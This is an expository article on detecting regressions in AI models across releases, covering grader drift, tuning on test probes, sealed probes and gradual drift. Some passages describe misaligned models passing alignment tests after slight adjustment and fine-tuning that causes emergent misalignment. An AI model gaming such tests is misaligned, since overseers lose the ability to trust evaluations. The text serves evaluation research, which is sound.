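When a language model scores the answers, an update to that model can look like a regression in the system under test. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* measured regressions from such updates in models that judge search results. With one grading prompt, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of 2.3%. Even this low rate would raise the measured failure rate by about 2 percentage points if all of those errors turned passes into failures. With another grading prompt, regression rates were much higher for nearly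 all model families.

The simplest protection against a change in the grader is to store every answer and rescore all versions with one frozen grader. If answers must be scored as they arrive, the analyst can check the grader against anchors, a fixed set of answers with human scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current grader score one anchor at regular intervals. A change in the product cannot alter the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from the grader.

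Li measures the evidence that the grader has changed with a running bet that starts at 1. For each new anchor score, the method multiplies the bet by 1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap), with the stake λ chosen beforehand. A second bet covers changes in the other direction. If the grader has not changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that a bet ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. The threshold is higher when several bets run at once. If the product monitor and the anchor monitor both raise an alarm within a set window, the method attributes the alarms to a change in the grader, because such a change makes the product alarm unreliable.

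In Li's experiments, the method identified an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash as a change of grader in all 60 runs. With a window of 300 items, it correctly identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs after the grading prompt became stricter. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of sequences where nothing had changed.

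### How many results a date needs

For the rise from 5% to 9%, the rule of Verzelen and colleagues (noise variance divided by squared change) gave a typical location error of about 39 results, or a tenth of a version. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the noise variance is about 0.052 and the squared change is 0.0001, so the error is about 520 results, or 1.3 versions. The search would often pick a neighbouring update instead of the one that caused the rise. The analyst would need about 5,200 results per version to bring the error back to a tenth of a version.

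These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The bound that Qian and colleagues prove on the location error is larger because it must hold with high probability, and it grows with the difficulty of fitting the segment model. For a single failure rate, the extra factor is at least of the order of ln 4,800, or 8.5, which raises 39 results to about 330, still less than one version. For a lasso that must find 5 relevant features among 1,000, the factor is about 5 × ln 1,000, or 35, and the bound exceeds three versions. A flexible model is worth the larger bound only if it reveals a change that a simpler model would miss.

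### A procedure

1. List the version boundaries from a changelog or a tracker. Choose the scoring rule, the tolerance and the minimum segment length before looking at any results.
2. Choose the probes, preferably sealed ones, whose results have never influenced development. Treat paraphrases of one prompt as a single probe, because a model can carry what it learns from one paraphrase over to another.
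3. Set aside some probes for testing the result. Divide the rest into five folds of whole probes with a similar mix of topics, and keep this division for every version and every segment.
4. Run each fold as a separate batch, and test every version on at least two days. If the old versions are still available, run them all in random order.
5. Store the answers and score them all with one frozen grader. If that is impossible, have the grader score human-labelled anchors alongside the answers.
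6. For each possible segment, fit the segment model on four folds, measure its loss on the fifth, and add up the losses over all five. Twelve versions have 78 segments and so need 390 fits, or 3,900 if recycled cross-validation also chooses among ten tuning values.
7. Minimise the total loss plus penalty by dynamic programming, over a range of penalties. If the results of one version differ between days by more than ordinary noise, measure gains against the larger variance.
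8. Repeat the search with a single failure rate and with other divisions into folds. If the date moves, report all the updates it moves between. Neighbouring dates with similar losses may also point to gradual drift.
9. Estimate the size of the change on the probes set aside in step 3, and compare it with the tolerance.
10. If the developer can rebuild the suspected version, reverse the parts of the update one at a time and run the probes again.

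## When developers tune on the probes

A developer tunes on the probes when it uses their results to decide how to train, prompt or choose a version. The scores can then improve by more than the behaviour they measure. For each version,

observed score = true behaviour + tuning gain + noise.

A version's true behaviour is the average score it would get on new prompts of the same kind. The tuning gain is how much better it scores on these particular probes because the developer consulted them. In the invented example, the scores are failure rates, so a version with a true rate of 5% and a tuning gain of 2 percentage points has an observed rate of 3%.

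Cross-fitting can't remove this gain, because the developer used all 400 probes before the analyst divided them into folds. With a gain of 2 points, each of the five folds has a failure rate of about 3%, so a segment model fitted to four of them correctly predicts that rate for the fifth. Held-out loss compares the probes only with each other, so it can't show that the rate on new prompts is 5%. Using more folds or different folds wouldn't change this. Splitting the data counters optimism inside the search because the analyst splits before fitting. To counter tuning, the split would have to come before the developer first sees the results.

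### How large the gain can be

The simplest way to tune is to build several candidates, run the probes on each and release the best. If 20 candidates all have a true failure rate of 5%, the observed rate of each on 400 probes has a standard deviation of √(0.0475/400), or 1.09 points. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, so the winner looks about 2 points better than it is. This bias, known as the winner's curse, is half the size of the 4-point regression in the example.

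Candidates for one release are seldom independent. They are often checkpoints of the same training run or rewrites of the same prompt, and they tend to succeed and fail on the same probes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this case. If e is the standard deviation of the errors specific to each candidate, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, then

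expected overstatement = κ × e²/√(s² + e²).

Errors that all candidates share don't add to the overstatement, because they don't affect which candidate wins. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, e falls from 1.09 to 0.55 points and the overstatement falls from 2.0 to 1.0. Real differences in quality also reduce the overstatement, because the choice then depends partly on quality. With independent errors and s equal to e, the overstatement is 1.4 points.

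Some of the gain disappears if the analyst reruns the probes on the released version. A rerun removes the part that arose because the winning candidate's answers happened to come out well, but not the part that arose because these 400 prompts happen to suit it. If each accounts for half of the variance, the rerun still shows a gain of about 1 point. An analyst who can rerun the probes should therefore never use the scores on which the developer based its choice.

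Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the winner's curse for the top entries of 14 public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They drew random subsets of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on every subset, and measured how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all tasks. After rescaling for the smaller number of tasks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest from a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

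Xu and colleagues point out that this bias also affects private benchmarks, since it comes from choosing among noisy scores and can arise even if no one has seen the questions. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A developer who has kept every candidate's result on every probe could also use their correction to estimate the gain from selection for each release and subtract it before the search.

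Repeated use of the same probes can produce much larger gains. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 items never used in these rounds. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items for selection, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

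In one of these tasks, sorting questions from bank customers, the loops with 16 items showed an average improvement of 12.5 points on their own scores, but accuracy on the unused items was 0.6 points lower than at the start. A changepoint search on the loops' own scores would have detected a large improvement that had not occurred.

### What the gain does to a changepoint search

If tuning improves every version by the same amount, the gain cancels out when versions are compared. For instance, if tuning lowers every failure rate in the example by 2 points, the rates rise from 3% to 7% instead of from 5% to 9%, and the best cut is still after version 7.

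Tuning seldom lowers the observed failure rate by exactly the same amount for every version, even when the developer tunes the same way each time. Scores are noisier at higher failure rates, so choosing the best of 20 independent candidates lowers the observed rate by 2.0 points when the true rate is 5% and by 2.7 points when it is 9%. A regression from 5% to 9% then looks like a rise from 3.0% to 6.3%. Training that removes a fixed share of the failures on the probes shrinks the apparent regression more. If it removes 40% of them, the observed rates are 3% and 5.4%, and the gain from the correct cut falls from 30.2 noise units to 17.6, barely above the penalty of 17.

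If tuning begins partway through the sequence, it can create a false improvement. Suppose the true rate is 5% throughout, but tuning makes it look 2 points better from version 7 onward. A cut after version 6 then improves the fit by 12.5 noise units. That is below the strict penalty of 17, but well above the 7.3 that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

Tuning can also hide a regression if both begin with the same update. A developer worried about version 8 might test more candidates for it than usual. If tuning lowers the observed rate by 2 points from that version on, the rate rises from 5% to only 7%. The cut after version 7 then gains 8.5 noise units instead of 30.2, and the search reports no change.

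Temporary tuning can lead the search to attribute a regression to the wrong update. Suppose the developer picks versions 8 and 9 as the best of 20 candidates on the probes, then stops selecting this way. The observed rates are 5% up to version 7, 6.3% for versions 8 and 9, and 9% from version 10. A cut after version 9 gains 21.4 noise units, while the correct cut, after version 7, gains 17.1. The search therefore attributes the regression to version 10, where only the developer's selection method changed.

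Replacing the probes can create a false regression. If every version so far had a true rate of 5% and a tuning gain of 2 points, the measured rate rises from 3% to 5% with the new probes. The new set may also be harder or easier. If a fifth of the variance comes from differences in difficulty, two random sets of 400 probes typically differ by about 0.7 points for that reason alone.

A milder form of this problem arises when a team turns each failure it finds into a new probe. Because the probe was chosen for that failure, the model version that failed will look bad on it, and the next version will tend to look better even if nothing has improved.

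### Evidence that tuning does little harm

The best evidence that tuning on test data is often harmless comes from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five tasks, two with images or simple signals and three with text. In each run, they trained 30 models of the same architecture with random hyperparameters. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set and the model with the highest accuracy on the test set, and compared the two on the test set.

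Choosing models on the test set gave every architecture a small but statistically significant advantage. The advantage was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods led to the same model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and task in the main comparison, the average advantage was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Rankings hardly changed, because tuning on the test set raised all the architectures' scores by similar amounts.

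This is reassuring for someone ranking models that were all tuned in the same way. It applies to a sequence of versions only if the developer's tuning stays the same throughout. If the developer starts tuning on the probes partway through, the analyst is comparing versions chosen on other data with versions chosen on the probes, and the later versions have the full advantage of that tuning. Fregonara and colleagues also accept that such comparisons favour the models tuned on the test set.

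Their comparison with run-to-run variation also understates the risk of tuning for a changepoint search. Their standard deviation includes variation from drawing new training and test data for every run, whereas an analyst runs the same probes each time. The search also averages over several versions, which reduces noise but not a gain that all the versions share. In the invented example, the standard error of the difference between the two segments is 0.76 points. An advantage of 1.0 to 1.6 points, as on MRPC, would matter there, but one of 0.1 points, as on CIFAR-10, would not.

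The study covers a mild form of tuning, a single random search over 30 settings. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that use earlier scores to choose what to try next could produce larger gaps. They also say they did not measure the effect of many teams reusing the same test set for years.

### A protocol for reporting tuned systems

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for scoring a system after an automatic search over prompts or programs. It works as follows:

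1. The search runs on its own development data and ends with a shortlist of candidates, which nobody may change afterwards.
2. The method takes a separate pool of test items and splits it at random into two halves.
3. It scores the candidates on one half and turns the scores into weights, with more weight for better candidates.
4. It computes the weighted average of their scores on the other half.
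5. It repeats the split ten times and averages the results. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the test items, gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

SIREN estimates the expected score of a rule that picks a candidate at random according to the weights, given the shortlist that this particular search produced. This is an unusual target, distinct from the true score of the one candidate that did best.

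Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four budgets. The best candidate's score on the full pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. For mathematics with random search, using the best candidate's score to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt was correct in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

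Most of that difference comes from the choice of reference value rather than the winner's curse. The reference value is the target of SIREN's own rule, which weights candidates almost equally. At the setting in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 30% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, which the best candidate should beat. When the researchers compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases.

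The protocol's separate pool is useful for locating a regression because the search never uses it. If the developer had tuned on that pool too, both halves of every split would contain the gain from tuning, just as folds do. The weighting is less suitable because users receive one version, and an average over a shortlist could dilute a fault that only the released candidate has. An analyst can instead run the released version on the separate pool.

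### Choosing checkpoints with 19 test cases

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tuning on a very small probe set for a widely used product. The model suggests edits while a programmer types. During training, the team took a checkpoint every 100 steps and ran it on 19 test cases it had collected mostly from earlier failures. It tested more often around promising checkpoints, for example every ten steps. The best checkpoints went on to larger benchmarks, then staff trials, and finally experiments with users.

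Across the two training runs that produced released models, checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 of the 19 cases. The first released model passed 19 and its successor 18, each the highest score in its run. Microsoft states that these scores are "not independent evidence of overall quality". Nine candidates for the second model had both a 19-case score and measures of users' behaviour, and the correlations between the score and those measures were only 0.06 to 0.13.

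An analyst who used the 19 cases as probes would see a nearly flat line at the top of the scale. The team releases only checkpoints that do well on these cases, so a regression elsewhere would not change the line. But the fall from 19 to 18 was real, because every checkpoint of the second model that the team evaluated failed the same case by duplicating code. Selection can't remove a fault that every candidate has, so a lasting fall on tuned probes deserves attention even when a rise does not.

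Results from real users can also contain a tuning gain. The team ran experiments with 24 candidates over the two phases and reported the effects of the released candidates from the same experiments it had used to choose them. Microsoft warns that this can inflate the effects.

### Choosing by a test and training against it

So far the developer has mostly used the probes to choose between finished candidates. Training a model to pass them is more damaging, as an example from discussions of AI safety shows. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that has the goals its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains one model after another until one passes, what is the chance that it is aligned?

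Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 pass. The first model to pass therefore has a 90/180, or 50%, chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny adjustment to pass, training will probably make that adjustment. Nearly every model then passes, so passing leaves the chance that a model is aligned at about 10%.

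A published reply accepts the arithmetic but not the general rule that developers should never train on such a test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models'. Training on the test usually pushes that ratio towards 1, but it may also raise the odds before the test, especially early on, when a model is too weak to fake its answers. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off even if the test became useless. The reply also questions whether the training ideas are independent, because they come from the same community and often resemble each other. Each failure is therefore evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too.

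The reply is right about building a good model, but a changepoint search needs probes that can detect when the model gets worse. Even in the favourable case, where tuning improves the model, the probes lose that ability. In an extreme example, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*) trained language models with fewer than 250 million parameters directly on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks. One model, trained on nine of the test sets, beat the best models on the leaderboard at the time on those nine but scored under 7% on the tenth.

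Using a test to choose models also makes it less useful for measurement, even when the selection works as intended. In the example, suppose that the developer's ideas get worse and only 1% produce an aligned model. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 8%, but the test results for released models don't change, because every released model has passed. The average number of models tried per release rises from 5.6 to 9.3. A record of how many candidates the developer rejected for each version can therefore reveal a decline that the released versions' scores do not.

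Most real tuning lies between these extremes. Developers look at earlier scores when deciding what to try next, and they usually want the highest score rather than just a passing one.

### Sealed probes

The most direct remedy is to keep some probes whose results never influence development. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, did this for a Tamil language model. A native speaker wrote 100 prompts after the training data was complete, and the team chose the final model before generating any answers to them. A language model judge preferred the final model to its predecessor by a net 30 points, with a 95% interval from 14.5 to 45. The final model also called the right software tool on all 25 prompts that tested this, but the team reported that result separately because it had used those prompts to choose a checkpoint.

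Developers can also use separate data to choose checkpoints. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, chose checkpoints on a fixed set of generated questions that shared no items with the benchmarks it reported.

The set of sealed probes has to be large. With 100 probes per version instead of 400, the expected gain from the correct cut in the invented example falls from 30.2 noise units to 7.6, which is hardly more than chance can produce. The expected gain reaches the penalty of 17 at about 225 probes per version. Similarly, Hu and Tang scored the first and last instruction of each loop on 64 unused items. Scoring on unused items removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, and they calculate that measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.

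Probes also stay sealed only until someone acts on their results. If they reveal a regression and the developer uses them to check its repair, they become tuned probes. An independent tester can delay this by reporting only the date and approximate size of a change and keeping the prompts and individual answers private. The developer then needs other probes to work on the repair.

### Rotation and limited access

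An analyst who follows a model for years has to replace sealed probe sets as they wear out. To avoid a false regression at the switch, the analyst should run the old and new sets on the same versions for a while. The average difference between their scores combines the old set's tuning gain with any difference in difficulty, and subtracting it puts the two series on one scale. With 400 probes in each set, the standard error of this difference is a little over 1 point for a single version, so the overlap should last for several versions. The developer must not start tuning on the new set during that time.

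A smoother alternative is to replace a quarter of the probes at every update, so that each probe serves for four versions. After the first few updates, every set contains the same mix of new and old probes, so its average tuning gain should be stable if the developer's habits don't change. Consecutive sets still differ a little in difficulty. Comparing two neighbouring versions only on the 300 probes they share would remove this difference, but those probes will have been in use for one version longer when the newer version is tested. If tuning gains grow with use, the newer version will look slightly better than it is.

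Another approach is to limit what the developer learns from each test. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed the "reusable holdout", which compares a result on the developer's own data with the same result on hidden data. If the two nearly agree, the developer sees only its own figure and learns almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they differ, it sees the hidden figure with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The guarantees hold even if the developer tries to exploit the hidden data. Fregonara and colleagues found much smaller effects in ordinary tuning than such worst-case theory allows.

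A simpler limit is to tell the developer only whether a candidate passed. Suppose a candidate passes if it fails at most 7% of the 400 probes. When the true failure rate is 5%, nearly every candidate passes, and the released one looks less than 0.1 points better than it is, compared with 2 points when the developer chooses the best of 20. But when the true rate has risen to 9%, only about one candidate in eleven passes, and a developer who keeps trying until one does will release a version that looks about 2.5 points better than it is. The rule therefore fails when there is a regression to find, unless the developer may submit only a few candidates for each release.

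### Dating the start of tuning

An analyst with both tuned and sealed probes can use the gap between them to work out when tuning began. Subtracting the tuned failure rate from the sealed one removes the true behaviour, which affects both, and leaves the tuning gain, a constant difference in difficulty, and noise. An overloaded server that raises both rates by the same amount cancels as well. The analyst can then search for changepoints in the sealed results and in the gap:

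| What happened | Failure rate on tuned probes | Failure rate on sealed probes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour got worse | Rises | Rises | Stays level |
| Tuning began | Falls | Stays level | Widens |
| Behaviour got worse as tuning began | Rises less, or not at all | Rises | Widens |
| The developer replaced the tuned probes | Rises | Stays level | Narrows |

The gap is noisier than either series alone. Suppose the regression and a tuning gain of 2 points both begin with version 8, and the analyst has 400 probes of each kind. The sealed probes show the regression at the full 30.2 noise units. The widening of the gap gives a signal of only 4.0 units, too little to date the start of tuning by a search. Reaching the penalty of 17 would take about 1,700 probes of each kind. A developer's record of when it first consulted the probes and how many candidates it tested for each release would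 settle the date much more easily.

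## Nearly homogeneous segments and gradual drift

A changepoint search assumes that behaviour stays constant between changes. In Qian and colleagues' model, all the results between two neighbouring changepoints have the same distribution. If a system instead gets slightly worse with every update, the search may still identify a single update as the cause.

### The segments that matter

The guarantee that Qian and colleagues prove for cross-fitting depends on how well the segment model predicts on nearly homogeneous segments, which consist almost entirely of one distribution. Formally, a segment that runs from s to e is nearly homogeneous if it contains at most one true changepoint and its ends lie close to two successive ones, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ:

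|s − τₖ₋₁| ≤ C × d/Δₖ₋₁ and |e − τₖ| ≤ C × d/Δₖ.

The start and end of the sequence also count as boundaries here. Δₖ, the signal of change k, is the extra expected loss per result from predicting with the model from the other side of the change. For a single failure rate, it is the squared change in the rate, here in units of the noise variance. The factor d, which Qian and colleagues write as d_acc, comes from their location bound and grows with the difficulty of fitting the segment model. C is a constant.

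In the invented example with one jump from 5% to 9%, d/Δ is about 330 results, as calculated earlier for a single failure rate. If C is 1, only the two true segments qualify, because the nearest other cut is 400 results away. If C is 2, the segments covering versions 1 to 6 and versions 1 to 8 also qualify.

On nearly homogeneous segments, the measured loss has to be close to the loss of the best possible model. On all other segments, the only requirement is that it not be much too low. Held-out loss meets this requirement easily, but in-sample loss can fail it because of optimism.

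The theory also needs enough data between changes. Qian and colleagues require the distance between successive changepoints to be at least

C′ × d × (max{1/Δₖ₋₁, 1} + max{1/Δₖ, 1}),

where C′ is a "sufficiently large" constant. The smaller the changes, the longer the stretches of constant behaviour have to be.

Suppose that the failure rate rises evenly over the 12 versions, from 5% in version 1 to 9% in version 12. Each of the 11 updates adds 0.36 percentage points, so each is a true changepoint with a tiny signal. The average noise variance is 0.0649 and the squared step is 0.0000132, so 1/Δ is about 4,900. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each version would therefore need roughly 4,900 results for the search to separate it from its neighbours, but the example has 400. Any segment of three or more versions contains at least two changepoints, so it cannot be nearly homogeneous, and the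 guarantee no longer applies.

### What the search reports

On an even ramp, the average failure rates before and after a cut differ by the same amount wherever the cut falls. With 12 versions, the difference is six steps, or 2.2 points. The gain from a cut then depends only on the factor m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), which is largest in the middle of the sequence. The search therefore favours the middle update, regardless of what changed in it.

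With 400 probes per version, the cut after version 6 gains 8.8 noise units, less than the penalty of about 17, so the search finds no change even though the failure rate has nearly doubled. With 1,600 probes, the same cut gains 35.2 units against a penalty of about 20, and the search estimates a 2.2-point jump between versions 6 and 7, where the true rise was 0.36 points. A second cut would gain only another 6.5 units, so the search stops at one cut.

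The gains from the neighbouring cuts give some warning. The table compares this ramp with the original jump after version 7, both with 1,600 probes per version:

| Cut after version | Gain on the ramp | Gain on the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.3 | 43 |
| 5 | 34.2 | 62 |
| 6 | 35.2 | 86 |
| 7 | 34.2 | 121 |
| 8 | 31.3 | 85 |
| 9 | 26.4 | 56 |

A ramp gives a rounded peak instead of the sharp one a jump gives. On the ramp, the cut after version 6 scores 1 unit higher than the cut after version 5, but the difference between them varies by chance by about 6.6 units, so repeating the search on other probes would often give a different date.

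The reported date also moves as versions accumulate. With 400 probes and a drift that continues at the same rate, the gain from the best cut first exceeds the penalty at version 16, and the search puts the change after version 8. By version 20, it puts the change after version 10.

More probes produce more false dates. Let the ramp have height H, in noise standard deviations, and let the search divide its n results into S equal segments. Each segment covers a rise of H/S, and an even rise of height h has a variance of h²/12 around its mean. Apart from a constant, the penalised loss is therefore

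nH²/(12S²) + γS.

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

S = (nH²/(6γ))^(1/3).

For the ramp with 1,600 probes per version, S is 1.6, and the best whole number of segments is two. The search finds three segments with 10,000 probes and six with 100,000. About 300,000 probes per version would be needed for all 11 updates to appear as changepoints. If there is one real jump, extra probes only make the estimate of its date more precise, so an analyst can help distinguish a jump from drift by comparing the dates found with half the probes and with all of them.

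### Why held-out data do not expose the false date

Cross-fitting doesn't help here, because a step predicts a ramp better than a constant does. With 1,600 probes, the search fits a rate of 5.9% to versions 1 to 6 and 8.1% to versions 7 to 12, and both are closer to the truth, on average, than a single rate of 7%. When whole probes are assigned to five folds, the cut after version 6 lowers the expected held-out loss by about 34 noise units, nearly as much as it lowers the in-sample loss.

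The false date arises because constant segments cannot fit a gradual drift. Every model with constant segments has this problem, and cross-fitting does not correct it because it removes only the optimism from fitting and scoring on the same results. Even with unlimited data, the best single cut would be in the middle of the ramp.

Testing the date on separate probes would make it look more convincing. If the analyst had set aside 800 of the 1,600 probes, the two halves of the sequence would differ on them by about 4.2 standard errors. That difference is real, but the update between versions 6 and 7 caused only a sixth of it. If the developer can reverse the update, doing so would reveal the error, because the failure rate would fall by 0.36 points instead of 2.2.

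### Jumps and ramps in training

Whether this matters in practice depends on how models change. Much of the recent evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Over about 40 training steps, they scored checkpoints on their completions of 240 unfinished sentences. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in scores between the two kinds of training stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, and then grew sharply. If a developer released one version from step 8 and the next from step 40, a changepoint search on those sentences would detect a jump.

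Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and the onset varied widely. Among the seven runs that showed the effect, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein define the last safe checkpoint as the latest one without a statistically significant decline. A steady decline would also stay below significance for a while, so these step numbers alone do not show that the change was abrupt. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch, which found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during such training and was the last part to degrade.

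In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that these transitions are as sharp as they look. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase, and about 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. This turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases.

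The scoring rule can also make a smooth change look abrupt. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a language model judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Suppose alignment scores have a standard deviation of 10 around an average that falls steadily from 90 to 10. The share of answers below 30 stays under 3% until the average reaches 50, then climbs to 98% as the average falls to 10. An analyst who has the raw scores should therefore search those for changepoints as well as the pass rates.

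A theoretical result supports this. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study fine-tuning on harmless tasks. At first, this fine-tuning barely moves the weights along the few directions that alignment depends on, but the curvature of the training objective then bends the path towards those directions. Under their assumptions, the movement along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the loss of alignment therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time.

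If the loss followed that curve exactly, only 6% of the final damage would have occurred by the halfway point of the run. A search for one changepoint over evenly spaced checkpoints would place it about 77% of the way through, even though the damage began at the start and grew gradually. The theorem assumes that the original model was optimally aligned and covers only small movements away from that model.

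### Jumps and ramps across versions

Users don't see the checkpoints between releases, so even a smooth decline within one training run appears as a single jump between versions. A gradual decline across versions requires several updates that each make the behaviour somewhat worse.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, produced such a sequence by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. Their safety score averages truthfulness, freedom from bias and the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. Their method, also called SafeAnchor, keeps the new training away from the weight directions that matter most for safety.

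| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

Every update did harm in both columns. If the score were a simple pass rate, separating each step in the first column from its neighbours would take between 7 and 33 results per version, ignoring constant factors. An analyst with several hundred probes might find most of those steps individually. The steps in the second column would take between about 140 and 450 results per version, so a developer who reduces the harm from each update also makes the remaining drift harder to date. The experiment used small models and no commercial release history, so it shows that ramps can happen but not how often they do.

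Most known incidents in deployed products, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update, were jumps. Drift is probably underreported, because people notice a sudden decline more easily and can trace it to an update.

A staged rollout can also make a sudden jump look like a gradual rise. Suppose the old version fails 5% of the time and the new one 9%, and the company moves 10%, 25%, 50% and then all of its traffic to the new version. An outside analyst who orders results by date would see failure rates of 5.4%, 6%, 7% and 9%. Overlapping faults that reach different users at different times, as in Claude Code, can similarly blur a series. If the provider reveals which version gave each answer, recording that information solves the problem for a staged rollout.

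### Models that allow gradual change

The simplest alternative to constant segments is a straight line. With 400 probes per version, the slope of the ramp is 3.4 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary trend test detects the drift that the changepoint search missed. An analyst can also fit a separate line to each segment and keep the rest of the search unchanged, including the cross-fitting. A ramp then needs one segment and a jump needs two nearly flat ones. Lines need longer segments than constants because a line fits the averages of any two versions exactly.

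Sometimes behaviour is stable for a while and then starts to drift. Vogt and Dette (2014), in *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, estimate when the drift begins without assuming that it is linear or has any other particular shape. For each point u in the sequence, they compare the running total up to every earlier point v with the total expected if the average had been constant up to u. The largest difference measures how much the average has varied up to u, and it is zero until the drift begins and positive afterwards.

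For failure rates of 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 7%, the measure stays at zero through version 4. At version 5 the total is 26, so the first four versions would account for 20.8 if the rate were constant. They account for 20, a difference of 0.8. At version 6 the largest difference is 2. In real data the measure is never exactly zero, so Vogt and Dette use a threshold that controls the chance of placing the start too early. They prove that the start is harder to locate when the drift sets in more smoothly. The method does not help if the drift began with the first update, because there is no stable stretch to compare with.

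Analysts often care more about when drift became unacceptable than about when it began. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) tests whether a slowly varying average has moved from its initial level by more than a chosen tolerance, and estimates when it first did so. In one simulation, the average fluctuated around 10 and then began to rise. It first moved more than 1 away from its initial level 79% of the way through the series. In many of the simulation's settings, an earlier estimator failed to detect this change in over 90% of runs.

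In the 12-version ramp, the first three versions have an average failure rate of 5.4%. Version 8 is the first to exceed that average by more than the tolerance of 2 points. Unlike the date from the changepoint search, this date has a clear meaning even though no single update caused the whole rise. However, it doesn't tell the developer which update to reverse.

A sequence may also contain both slow drift and a real jump. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, treat slow movement as a random walk, in which the level moves by a small random amount at each step. Their full model also lets the noise at one time point depend on the noise before it. Without that dependence, and with yᵥ as the measured failure rate of version v and μᵥ as its estimated true rate, the quantity to minimise is

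Σ (yᵥ − μᵥ)²/σ² + Σ min{(μᵥ − μᵥ₋₁)²/s², β}.

Here σ² is the noise variance of one version's measured rate, s is the typical size of the drift per update, and β is the penalty for a jump. The penalty for a small movement grows with its square, while a large movement gets the fixed penalty β and counts as a changepoint. If s is 0.4 points and β is 5, the threshold is 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9 points. Each step of the ramp then has a penalty of 0.8 as drift, so the method reports no changepoint. A 4-point jump would have a penalty of 100 as drift but only 5 as a jump.

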